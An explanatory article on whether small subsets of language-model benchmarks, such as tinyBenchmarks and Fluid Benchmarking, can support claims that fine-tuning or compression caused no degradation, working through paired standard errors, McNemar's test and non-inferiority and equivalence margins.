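# Can small benchmark subsets show that a change to a language model caused no degradation?

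## What a claim of no degradation says and why small subsets are used to make it

Developers usually change a large language model after its main training. They may fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, or compress it, usually by storing its internal numbers at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They may also try to make it safer, for instance by training it to forget dangerous material. Any of these changes can unintentionally damage other abilities, so developers test the model before and after, often on a small subset of a standard benchmark, and report whether it lost any abilities.

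Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to handle customer-support requests, then gives the original and fine-tuned versions the same 100 general-knowledge questions. The original gets 72 right and the fine-tuned version gets 71. The team writes "no degradation" in its release notes.

A one-question gap is small and may well mean nothing. But the 100 questions matter only as evidence of what the model can do elsewhere, which is what the release note is about. Whether scores of 72 and 71 support the note's claim depends on what "no degradation" means and what the 100 questions represent.

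### Items, scores and the price of running everything

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, together with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest case, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. MMLU, probably the most familiar benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 topics, from logic to law and medicine, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems in its test set, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Some benchmarks give partial credit, and some weight their topics so that a topic with few items counts as much as one with many, but right-or-wrong items and a plain average are enough to follow the argument here.

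The scoring rule alone can substantially change a model's measured accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one unchanged model's GSM8K answers, altering only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A before-and-after comparison therefore isolates the effect of changing the model only if the team keeps everything else fixed, including the items, prompts and scoring.

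Sometimes people should run the whole benchmark instead of a subset. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) evaluated 72 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) on seven benchmarks in about 288 hours of graphics-processor time. That is a fifth of the roughly 1,440 hours it took to train them, which is not trivial but not prohibitive.

Running a full benchmark can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022, at between $85 and $10,926 per model in access fees, or 540 to 4,200 processor-hours for models the evaluators ran themselves. Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, cost even more. One leaderboard project spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine agent benchmarks once, and running each test eight times would cost roughly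 $320,000.

Developers also test the same model repeatedly, which multiplies the compute needed. The Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how abilities develop during training. Evaluating checkpoints on that scale can take more compute than training the models did.

Steering means altering a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction. Researchers normally want to try many strengths or angles, so steering studies also require many benchmark runs. *Angular Steering* (2025) tested an angle every 10 degrees around a full circle, or 36 settings per model, and ran each setting through tinyBenchmarks, a published set of cut-down benchmarks. It concluded that steering "effectively preserves benchmark accuracies" around the circle, though it also describes a region where accuracy fell on every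 benchmark. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 2,000 MMLU questions at random once and reused them for every model and steering strength.

A subset is a small group of items run in place of the full benchmark. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) used 280 of the 12,032 items in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 200 of the 1,319 in GSM8K, which cut testing time from an estimated 200 days to about 7. The paper examined how limited hardware affects speed, memory and energy use, and states that it did not aim to produce a fine ranking of models. Subsets of this size seem reasonable for that purpose.

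In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) recommend subsets for much the same jobs: trying out versions during development, screening candidates, and repeated validation. They note that researchers still often need the full benchmark for formal reporting and that no compression ratio is safe across benchmarks. They also warn that a subset can preserve the overall ranking of models and still reverse two that are close together. That warning applies directly to parity claims, which state that a changed model performs as well as the original, because a model and its fine-tuned copy are about as close together as two models get.

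### Four things "no degradation" can mean

The weakest reading of a no-degradation claim is that the team looked for a difference and did not detect one. That test result depends on how thoroughly the team looked. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, points out that a failure to find a significant difference is equally consistent with the two systems performing alike and with the experiment being too small to tell. Testing ten items instead of 100 therefore makes it easier to report no difference, even though the smaller test is less able to catch degradation.

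Researchers do treat a drop they couldn't detect as no drop at all. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares a model put through an existing method of unlearning (training a model to forget chosen material) with one put through the same method plus the paper's addition. Of 13 measures, eight rose and none fell by more than 3.7 percentage points. Every difference was within 1.2 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a result), and on that basis the paper describes capability as "preserved". It applies the same standard to the gains and doesn't call them an improvement. The largest fall was on HumanEval, where accuracy went from 45.1% to 41.5%, a difference of six problems out of 164. A drop of 3.7 points in programming ability would matter to many users. It was accepted because a benchmark of 164 problems can't distinguish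 such a drop from chance, so the table would have looked much the same if the drop were real.

A stronger reading is that any drop is smaller than a stated margin, which is the largest drop the tester would consider unimportant and is fixed before the test. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority claim. Krishnamachari advises basing the margin on something outside the experiment, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than picking a round number. The right margin differs from case to case. For every 100 questions, a fall in accuracy from 72% to 71% raises the number of errors from 28 to 29, while a fall from 98% to 97% raises it from two to three, which the second model's users may notice.

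It also matters whether the acceptable drop is chosen before or after the results are measured. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write code in a specialised language. It reports "minimal degradation" of at most 2.6 points on three general benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on 9,183 MMLU questions, by 1.5 points on a 200-problem subset of GSM8K (three problems) and by 0.6 points on HumanEval (one problem). The 2.6-point figure is the largest drop measured, so a drop of 3.4 points could have been reported in the same words. A team that had committed to a 2-point margin beforehand would have had to report that the MMLU drop exceeded it.

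Equivalence within a margin adds an upper limit, so the changed model is neither worse nor better than the original by more than the margin. A release note often doesn't need this limit, since customers don't complain when a model improves. The limit matters when the changed model has to stand in for the original, as when a laboratory studies a compressed copy because the original costs too much to run. A copy that scored five points higher would be a poor guide to the original, even though the higher score might be welcome in a product.

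The last reading is that the two models give the same answer to everything. Few developers mean this literally, but "lossless" and "unchanged" suggest it, and a user whose software depends on a model's particular behavior may well read the claim that way.

Identical behaviour would guarantee equivalence at any margin, and equivalence at a given margin guarantees that any drop is smaller than that margin. Neither implication holds in reverse. "No difference detected" implies none of these claims. A team can also detect a difference between models that are equivalent at a given margin. With enough items, it could detect a real drop of half a point and also show that the drop is well inside a 2-point margin. In the customer-support case, the team presumably means that any drop is too small to matter, which is a claim about a margin that the team hasn't named.

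### How gains and losses cancel

The two scores in the example, 72 and 71, don't show which items each version got right, though the team already has that information on disk. Suppose the full record looks like this.

| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 65 | 7 | 72 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The changed model lost seven items that the original had answered correctly and gained six that the original had missed. The net change is the changed model's accuracy minus the original's, here −1 percentage point. The flip rate is the share of items that one model got right and the other got wrong, here 13 in 100. The net change is smaller than the flip rate because the six gains cancelled six of the seven losses.

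Other tables would give the same two scores. At one extreme, the changed model loses one item and gains none, for a flip rate of 1%. At the other, it loses 29 and gains all 28 that the original had missed, for a flip rate of 57%. A reader who sees only "72 versus 71" can't tell these cases apart. Even a tie is weak evidence that two models behave the same. Singh found that in most of the published comparisons where a compressed model matched its original's score, the two models got different sets of items right.

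The flip rate can matter to some users even when the total holds steady. If the seven lost items all concern drug doses and the six gained ones are scattered over history and geography, a hospital has a problem that the net change doesn't show. But not every flip comes from the fine-tuning. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so the original model might get a few items right in one run and wrong in another. One run of each version can't separate this run-to-run noise from the effects of the change. The flip rate also counts only changes between right and wrong, so it misses a change from one wrong answer to another, and even a flip rate of zero wouldn't show that the two versions behave identically.

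Gains and losses do not always cancel out, and a small check can expose serious damage. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) trained small models to plan the use of a fixed set of industrial software tools, then gave them 100 multiple-choice questions from three general benchmarks to see how much general ability they had lost. They report a trade-off between skill at tool planning and accuracy on the general questions, which depended on how many parameters they trained. If the customer-support model had lost 25 of its 100 items and gained five, the damage would be clear without much statistical analysis. Seven lost and six gained is harder to interpret, because one would expect such a result if the fine-tuning had done no net harm but could also easily see it after a moderate amount of harm.

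### What the hundred items are meant to speak for

Suppose the team drew its 100 questions at random from MMLU. It might want to know how the two versions would compare on all 14,042 questions, which it could settle by running both on the full benchmark. Or it might want to know whether the fine-tuning has weakened the model's general knowledge, as tested by MMLU-style questions that nobody has written yet. A full run can't settle that, because MMLU is itself only a sample of such questions.

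*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance published in February 2026 by the US standards institute, NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. The guidance uses results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that the uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because the benchmark's items are only a selection from all the similar items. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy remains inconclusive.

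With a random subset of 100 of MMLU's 14,042 items, over 99% of the benchmark is unseen, so the error from having drawn these 100 items and not another 100 (item-sampling error) is nearly as large for the full MMLU score as for general knowledge. The difference grows with the size of the subset. Once the team has run all of MMLU, the MMLU score has no item-sampling error, but the estimate of general knowledge still does. Developers usually write as though they mean the wider ability. The FORM paper, for example, sets out to verify that fine-tuning "preserves general reasoning" and tests this on three benchmarks.

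The designers of a curated subset choose its items to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that 100 chosen items could do this for MMLU with an average error of about 2 points. Even when the estimate is accurate, drawing a conclusion about general knowledge from the MMLU score requires a further inference.

These subsets are also designed to estimate one model's score, whereas a parity claim concerns the gap between two models' scores. An average error of 2 points is tolerable for placing a new model on a leaderboard, but it is twice the drop in the customer-support example. The errors for an original and its fine-tuned copy might largely cancel when the team subtracts one score from the other, since both versions answer the same items. How much they cancel depends on how the designers chose those items and on whether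 the fine-tuned copy still behaves like the models the designers used to choose them.

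## How a hundred items are chosen to stand in for thousands

A team that wants to run 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions has to decide which 100 to use and how to turn the answers into an estimate of the full score. The two decisions are connected, because an unbalanced set of questions can still give a good estimate if the scoring corrects for the imbalance.

Methods differ mainly in the information they use. Random sampling needs only a list of the items. Many better-known methods also use recorded answers from source models, which are models that somebody has already run on the whole benchmark. Others use the new model's answers so far to choose which items to ask next. Ling and colleagues sort the methods in their survey largely by the information each one uses.

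| Family | What decides which items the new model answers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | Chance, or the text and topics of the items | 10 |
| Historical-response | Past answers of source models | 26 |
| Target-conditioned | A cheap first look at the new model, after which the items stay fixed | 15 |
| Cross-benchmark | Overlap between several benchmarks | 14 |
| Adaptive item selection | The new model's answers so far | 21 |
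| Sequential stopping | The new model's answers so far, which settle when to stop | 15 |

The other 18 of the 119 papers mainly study redundancy and reliability rather than offer a method. Random sampling belongs to the content-based family, Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks to the historical-response family, and Fluid Benchmarking to adaptive item selection.

### Drawing items by chance

The simplest method is to draw items at random and report the share the model gets right. Stanford's HELM suite cut its costs by running 1,000 items per dataset instead of the full test set. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the suite, lists the smaller sample as a limitation and stresses that comparisons between models therefore need significance tests.

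Stratified sampling adds the rule that every topic gets the same number of items, give or take one. If a team spreads 100 items over MMLU's 57 subjects, 43 subjects get two items and 14 get one, so no subject is left out by chance. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) proposed stratified sampling for HELM, which ran every item with three different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The paper also found that drawing combinations of item and prompt at random gave more reliable results for the same number of model calls.

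Choosing items at random requires no assumptions about how models behave, so it works as well for new models as for familiar ones. Ordinary sampling theory also gives the size of the likely error. With 100 items that error is large: a model that would score 70% on the full benchmark scores between about 65% and 75% on the subset only two times in three.

### Anchor points

Benchmarks contain a lot of repetition. If a model's confidence on question 12 reliably predicts its confidence on question 340, there is little point in asking both. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) builds a selection method on this observation.

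One method measures how strongly each pair of items correlates across the source models, using the probability that each model gave to the correct answer. An algorithm then picks a fixed number of items, called anchors, so that every remaining item correlates as strongly as possible with one of them. Each anchor represents the cluster of items that correlate with it more strongly than with any other anchor. Its weight is the cluster's share of the benchmark, so an anchor for 300 of 6,000 items has a weight of 0.05.

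The tests covered 87 combinations of models and prompts on six language-understanding tasks. Ten randomly chosen combinations served as sources, and the method ranked the other 77 using between 1 and 30 anchors. Its rankings matched the full-benchmark rankings more closely than rankings based on random items did. In one demonstration, the method used 30 anchors to predict a model's answers to the other 842 items of a sentiment benchmark, with 92% agreement.

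That accuracy is impressive for finding a model's weak areas but less reassuring for a parity claim, because an 8% error rate on 842 items means about 67 wrong predictions, and a light fine-tune might flip fewer items than that. Vivek and colleagues don't aim to replace large benchmarks, and they note that anchors can do worse than random items once the subset gets large. They also found a small group of unusual items that the anchors predicted badly regardless of the random seed or the number of anchors, so the anchors would be a poor way to detect a modification that damaged those items.

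### The model behind tinyBenchmarks

Many popular benchmarks record only whether an answer was right, so Polo and colleagues adapted the anchor idea to right-or-wrong data. Their simpler version lists whether each source model answered an item correctly, then uses k-means clustering to group items with similar lists. But these patterns may change as models change, and clustering works poorly when each list has hundreds of entries.

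Their preferred version replaces the long list with a short description of each item, which they get from item response theory (IRT). Psychometricians developed IRT for standardised exams such as the SAT. It predicts a test-taker's chance of answering an item correctly from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In tinyBenchmarks the formula is

P(model *l* gets item *i* right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α*ᵢ* · θ*ₗ* + β*ᵢ*))

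Here θ*ₗ* is a list of numbers giving the language model's abilities, and α*ᵢ* is a list of the same length giving how much the item draws on each ability. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. β*ᵢ* is a single number, and a higher value means a harder item. The formula is called a "two-parameter multidimensional model" because it describes each item with two parameters, α and β, and uses several abilities instead of one. The researchers tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted answers they had held back. They don't define the abilities in advance, and the abilities needn't match anything a person would name.

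Suppose there are two abilities, a model has θ = (1.0, 0.5), and an item has α = (1.5, 1.0) and β = 0.6. Then α · θ is 2.0, and the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%. If fine-tuning lowered the second ability from 0.5 to −0.5, the chance would fall to about 60%. The chance would not change for an item whose second α is zero.

Fitting this formula to the source models' answers gives an α and a β for every item. K-means then sorts the benchmark's items into 100 clusters by α and β, and the item nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its anchor. As in Anchor Points, an anchor's weight is its cluster's share of the benchmark, with an adjustment for MMLU so that all 57 subjects count equally. In the resulting subset, tinyMMLU, the subjects with the largest total weights are high school psychology, elementary mathematics and professional law.

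### From a hundred answers to one score

The most direct estimate adds up the weights of the anchors that the new model gets right. Polo and colleagues also offer an estimate called p-IRT, for "performance-IRT", which fills in the missing answers. It holds every item's α and β fixed and finds the abilities θ that make the new model's observed answers most likely. It then puts those abilities into the formula to get a predicted chance of success on each item the model hasn't seen:

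p-IRT = (right answers observed + sum of predicted chances on the items not run) / all items

When a team runs 100 items out of 14,042, the observed answers make up 0.7% of the p-IRT average, and predictions make up the rest. The p-IRT estimate therefore varies little from one subset to another, but it can be consistently wrong if the prediction formula describes the model badly.

The final estimate, gp-IRT (the g is for "generalized"), is a blend of the two:

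gp-IRT = λ × weighted anchor score + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on which ingredient is likely to be further off:

λ = *b*² / (σ²/*n* + *b*²)

Here *n* is the number of items run, σ² is the variance of the answers, and *b* is the typical error of the IRT predictions. The researchers estimate *b* by predicting the scores of source models they left out of the fit. For anchor items they divide σ² by four as a rule of thumb, assuming that anchors halve the random error. If σ² is 0.21, as it is for a model that gets 70% right, and *b* is 2 percentage points, then λ is 0.19 with 30 anchor items, 0.43 with 100 and 0.79 with 500, so the estimate relies more on the real answers as more items are run.

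To illustrate the calculation, suppose a benchmark's ten items fall into three clusters, and the new model answers only one anchor item from each cluster.

| Cluster | Weight | Answer on the anchor | Predicted chances on the items not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 items) | 0.5 | Right | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 |
| B (3 items) | 0.3 | Wrong | 0.4, 0.3 |
| C (2 items) | 0.2 | Right | 0.6 |

The weighted anchor score is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%. p-IRT adds the two right answers to predicted chances totalling 4.5, which gives 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. If λ is 0.6, gp-IRT is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 65% = 68%.

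### How close the estimates came

To test the method, Polo and colleagues collected the item-by-item results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public Hugging Face ranking that combined MMLU with five other benchmarks. They used three-quarters of the models as source models. For the remaining quarter, they estimated scores from small subsets of items and compared the estimates with the models' scores on the full benchmarks.

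The researchers split the models into source and test sets in two ways. A random split tests whether the method works on models much like the source models. A split by date, with the newest quarter held back for testing, is closer to real use because a team always tests a model that is newer than the records. With 100 MMLU items, the average error was about 2 points under both splits. On a random split with 99 test models, the error stayed within 4 points for every model but one, which had an extremely low score. Holding back the newest three-quarters of the models, about three months' worth, barely changed the results.

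Random drawing needed more than 400 MMLU items to match these results, and the method worked nearly as well on models specialised in fields such as code or biology. The source data were free to download, and the extra calculation takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. For a rough estimate of a new model's MMLU score, there seems to be little reason to run the other 13,942 questions.

Later methods are more accurate. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) discard near-duplicate items and then use a genetic algorithm to search for a good subset. The algorithm starts from many random subsets, keeps those that best predict the source models' full scores, and combines and randomly alters them over many rounds. The method's typical error on MMLU was 1.8 points with 100 items and 0.6 points with 500.

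All IRT methods rely on estimates of item properties, and these estimates are often rough. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the estimates come from tens or hundreds of models, far fewer test-takers than a large human exam has. Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't add test-takers, and closely related models can break the assumption that test-takers are independent. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer hard ones, and they advise updating the subset with data from newer models.

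### Choosing items during the test

A fixed subset gives every model the same questions. A strong model will almost certainly get many of them right, and a weak one will almost certainly get many wrong, so those answers provide little information about either model. To address this, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used a method from computerised exams, which choose each question based on the answers so far.

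Their IRT model is simpler than the one in tinyBenchmarks. Each language model has a single ability θ on a given benchmark. Each item has a difficulty *b* (unrelated to the *b* in the formula for λ) and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. That chance, *p*, is 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))). An item's Fisher information, *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*), measures how much the item would sharpen the ability estimate. For an item with *a* = 2, the information is 1 when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, but only 0.19 when the chance is 95%.

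The test gives every model the same first item. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level, so a right answer usually leads to a harder item. The test stops after a fixed number of items or once the estimate is precise enough. Under the precision rule, testing one model on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. The procedure also tends to avoid mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU items, random subsets contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while subsets chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01.

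Hofmann and colleagues fitted their item properties to 102 source models and followed six other models through training, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. They measured how jumpy each training curve was by adding up the sizes of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and dividing by the overall change from start to finish. A perfectly steady climb would give about 1. With 100 items per benchmark, random subsets averaged 19.8. Fluid Benchmarking did better, at 6.1, and TinyBenchmarks did worse, at 30.5.

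A team checking for degradation would need to adapt the procedure. If the original and the fine-tuned model answer one item differently, the procedure may give them different items from then on, so the team can no longer count gains and losses over a common list. It could avoid this by giving the fine-tuned model the same items that the procedure chose for the original. The procedure also estimates ability rather than accuracy, so the team would need to convert a margin of 2 percentage points to the ability scale. Because there is only one ability estimate per benchmark, a loss confined to one of MMLU's 57 subjects could easily go undetected.

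### Error in one score and error in a difference

The original model and its altered copy are very similar, so a subset that overestimates one model's full-benchmark score will probably overestimate the other's too. Part of that error should cancel when the team subtracts one score from the other.

How well this works depends on how alike the two errors are:

estimated change = true change + (error for the copy − error for the original)

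Suppose the original's true score is 72% and the copy's is 70%. If the subset overstates both by 3 points, the team sees 75% and 73%, and the estimated drop of 2 points is correct. If the subset instead understates the original by 2 points and overstates the copy by 2, the team sees 70% and 72% and reports a gain. If those errors are reversed, it sees 74% and 68%, a drop of 6 points. In the last two cases, each score is off by no more than the published average error.

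The more strongly the two errors correlate, the more they cancel. If both have a spread (standard deviation) of *s* and their correlation is *r*, the spread of the error in the difference is *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)). With a spread of 2 points for each score, the difference has a spread of 0.9 points when the correlation is 0.9, 2 points when it is 0.5, and 2.8 points when the errors are unrelated. So the difference is more accurate than a single score only if the correlation is above 0.5. The correlation can't be calculated from the published average error.

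Some errors in tinyBenchmarks are common to both versions, since the team uses the same anchors, weights, item properties and λ for each. But the versions differ on the items that flipped, and the parity claim is about those items. The ten-item benchmark shows how this can go wrong. Say the original would get seven of the ten right. After fine-tuning, it gets two of those seven wrong, both in cluster A and neither of them the anchor. The true score falls from 70% to 50%, but the fine-tuned copy gives the same three answers on the anchors as the original did, so the weighted score doesn't change. Neither does the p-IRT estimate, which stays at 68% because the fitted abilities depend only on those three answers. Both methods therefore estimate a drop of zero.

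The anchors can also overstate a drop. If the copy loses only the anchor of cluster C, the true drop is 10 points, but the weighted anchor score falls by 20. The same kind of error can occur with 100 anchors, but it will be milder because each flip moves the estimate much less and errors in opposite directions partly offset each other.

The subset's reliability therefore depends on whether a modification that changes the answer on an anchor also changes the answers in its cluster, and in the same proportion. The clusters come from differences between source models, which vary in size, training data and general quality, so items that strong models get right and weak models get wrong will end up together. There is no particular reason to expect unlearning or 4-bit compression to damage a model in the same pattern, although a modification that simply made the model a bit weaker overall might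 well do so. Polo and colleagues compared estimated scores with true scores one model at a time, and also compared rankings of many models. A test of whether a subset can support parity claims would run many pairs of original and altered models on the full benchmark and compare the estimated change for each pair with the true change.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that were identical except for the random numbers they started from. The models' scores had a spread of 0.21 points on the full 10,042 items of HellaSwag and 2.42 points on the 100-item tinyBenchmarks subset, using the gp-IRT estimate. The subset still gave a good estimate of the average score, 68.8% against a true 70.1%. But two of these models would typically differ by about 0.3 points on the full benchmark and by more than 3 on the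 subset. The spread also rose from 0.80 to 1.86 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 0.41 to 1.49 on GSM8K.

Much of this would happen with any 100 items. Cutting a benchmark to a hundredth of its size multiplies the random error by about ten, which would raise 0.21 to about 2.1. So on HellaSwag, careful selection greatly improves the estimate of a single score but seems not to have improved estimates of the differences between near-identical models. Ten separately trained models probably disagree on more items than an original and a lightly fine-tuned copy do, so a parity check may face less noise, by an amount that depends on the flip rate.

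Madaan and colleagues also compared 70 varied models and found that tinyBenchmarks could reverse up to 12% of the pairwise comparisons, with more reversals among the better models. They conclude that IRT-based subsets are promising for estimating one model's average, but they urge caution when comparing models and write of a "false promise" of IRT. Hofmann and colleagues confirm that earlier IRT-based subsets add noise, but blame the fixed choice of items and not IRT itself. Their results support this explanation, since neighbouring checkpoints are also closely related models and Fluid Benchmarking gave much smoother curves than random items did. But a smooth training curve is evidence that the method tracks steady improvement, while a parity check needs it to detect a small loss that may be confined to a few kinds of question.

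## What statistical theory says a small sample can show

The customer-support comparison is easiest to analyse if the team drew its 100 questions at random from MMLU, because sampling theory then gives the likely error in the result. The original model answered 72 questions correctly and the fine-tuned copy answered 71. The copy missed seven questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered six that the original had missed.

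### The error in a paired difference

Give each item a value for what the fine-tuning did to it: −1 if the copy lost it, +1 if the copy gained it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these 100 values is (6 − 7)/100, or −0.01, which is the net change. Their variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Squaring turns every flip into a 1 and leaves the zeros alone, so the average of the squares is simply the flip rate. Dividing by the number of items gives the variance of the net change:

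variance = (flip rate − net change²) / number of items

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for checking whether a faster or cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy. For the customer-support team, it gives a variance of (0.13 − 0.0001)/100, or about 0.0013. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 1-point drop, from a drop of 8.1 points to a gain of 6.1.

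The squared net change has little effect on the precision, which depends mainly on the flip rate and the number of items. The benchmark's difficulty doesn't appear in the formula. If two versions of a model agree on nearly every item, a modest sample can estimate the net change fairly precisely, even on a benchmark where both score poorly.

If the team had kept only the two totals, it would have to treat them as scores from two unrelated samples and add their variances, 0.72 × 0.28/100 and 0.71 × 0.29/100. The standard error would be 6.4 points, and the interval would run from a drop of 13.5 points to a gain of 11.5. This interval is nearly twice as wide as the paired one because it does not account for both versions tending to fail on the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends paired standard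 errors wherever two models answer the same items. Kübler and colleagues show that in a typical case for compressed models, with accuracy near 50% and a flip rate of 10%, the unpaired method overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

Overstating the error makes it easier for a team to claim that a drop is "within the error bars." It is a safe mistake when the team wants to prove an improvement, because it makes that test harder to pass.

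### What a non-significant result leaves open

The standard significance test for this kind of data is McNemar's, from 1947. It ignores the 87 items on which the two versions agree and uses only the 13 flips. If the fine-tuning did no net harm, each flip was as likely to be a gain as a loss. The one-sided *p*-value is the probability, on that assumption, of at least seven losses in 13 flips. It is exactly 0.5, far above any conventional threshold for evidence of degradation.

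It is not much evidence of parity either. With 13 flips, the exact test reaches the 5% level only if at least ten are losses, which would be a net drop of at least 7 points. Kübler and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real drop. If the fine-tuning had caused a true drop of 2 points, with the same flip rate, a test on 100 items would detect it about one time in seven. It would detect a true drop of 5 points about 40% of the time, so the team would probably report "no significant difference" even after a loss that serious.

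The lower end of a 90% confidence interval matches a one-sided test at the 5% level, because the interval leaves a 5% chance of error on that side. For the team, that lower end is −6.9 points, so the data rule out drops larger than 6.9 points but not smaller ones.

McNemar's *p*-value can't replace that interval. Suppose the two versions had answered 10,000 items and still only 13 had flipped, with seven losses and six gains. The *p*-value would again be 0.5, since the test ignores items that didn't flip. But the net change would be a hundredth of a point, with a 90% interval of less than a tenth of a point either way. The same *p*-value can therefore occur with very strong or very weak evidence of parity.

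Medical statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers reported calculating that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, if it existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

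Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which had found a statistically significant benefit. When pooled, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors had been slow to recognise it because most of the individual results were non-significant. A team that finds a small, non-significant drop on each of six small benchmarks could make the same mistake if it treats each result separately as evidence of no degradation instead of pooling them.

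Despite these warnings, researchers have often claimed equivalence because a test found no significant difference. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence, and found that 67% claimed it from a non-significant test of difference, while only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect" and found that almost all relied on non-significance. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that counting two non-significant results as a successful replication gives researchers an incentive to use small samples, because they can nearly always achieve such a success by making the samples small enough.

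### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team starts from the assumption that the fine-tuned copy is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to overturn that assumption. With a margin of 2 points, the steps are:

1. Fix the margin, and the reason for it, before running anything.
2. Run both versions on the same random items and calculate the net change and its paired standard error.
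3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the net change.
4. If the result is above −2 points, conclude that any drop is smaller than 2 points. Otherwise, conclude nothing about parity.

A copy that is really worse by 2 points or more will pass at most about 5% of the time. The customer-support team gets −1 − 5.9 = −6.9, so its copy doesn't pass. This means that 100 items were too few to rule out a drop of 2 points or more, not that the change caused harm.

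An equivalence test adds the same check at the upper end of the margin. In the usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), the team also adds 1.645 standard errors to the net change and requires the result to be below +2. The result is +4.9, so the copy fails this check too. Together, the two checks require the whole 90% interval to lie inside the margin. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) sets out this rule for biologists. A 90% interval gives a 5% error rate because a true difference can lie beyond only one end of the margin at a time, so the team risks only one 5% error.

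Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that it acts like the original. Under the convention Tomek and colleagues describe, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs must fall between 0.80 and 1.25. A few language-model evaluations now use stated margins too. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) set a margin of 10 points in advance for the difference in scores between English and Korean versions of the same logic puzzles. All 12 models they analysed met it, and the largest gap was 5.0 points. Many people would call that a real difference, but because the margin is stated, readers can judge whether it is reasonable.

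If the team ran 10,000 items and the copy again lost 7% of them and gained 6%, the 90% interval would run from −1.6 to −0.4 points. The copy would then be detectably worse but still equivalent within the margin. Lakens lists three other possible outcomes: equivalent with no detectable difference, different and not equivalent, and undetermined, which is the result from 100 items.

The margin is the hardest thing to choose, and statistics can't determine it. Lakens proposes that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect reliably. This rule seems poorly suited to release notes. With 100 items and a 13% flip rate, it would give a margin of about 9 points for a non-inferiority test. A developer whose model passed could truthfully claim to have excluded a drop of more than 9 points, but few would describe that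 as "no degradation".

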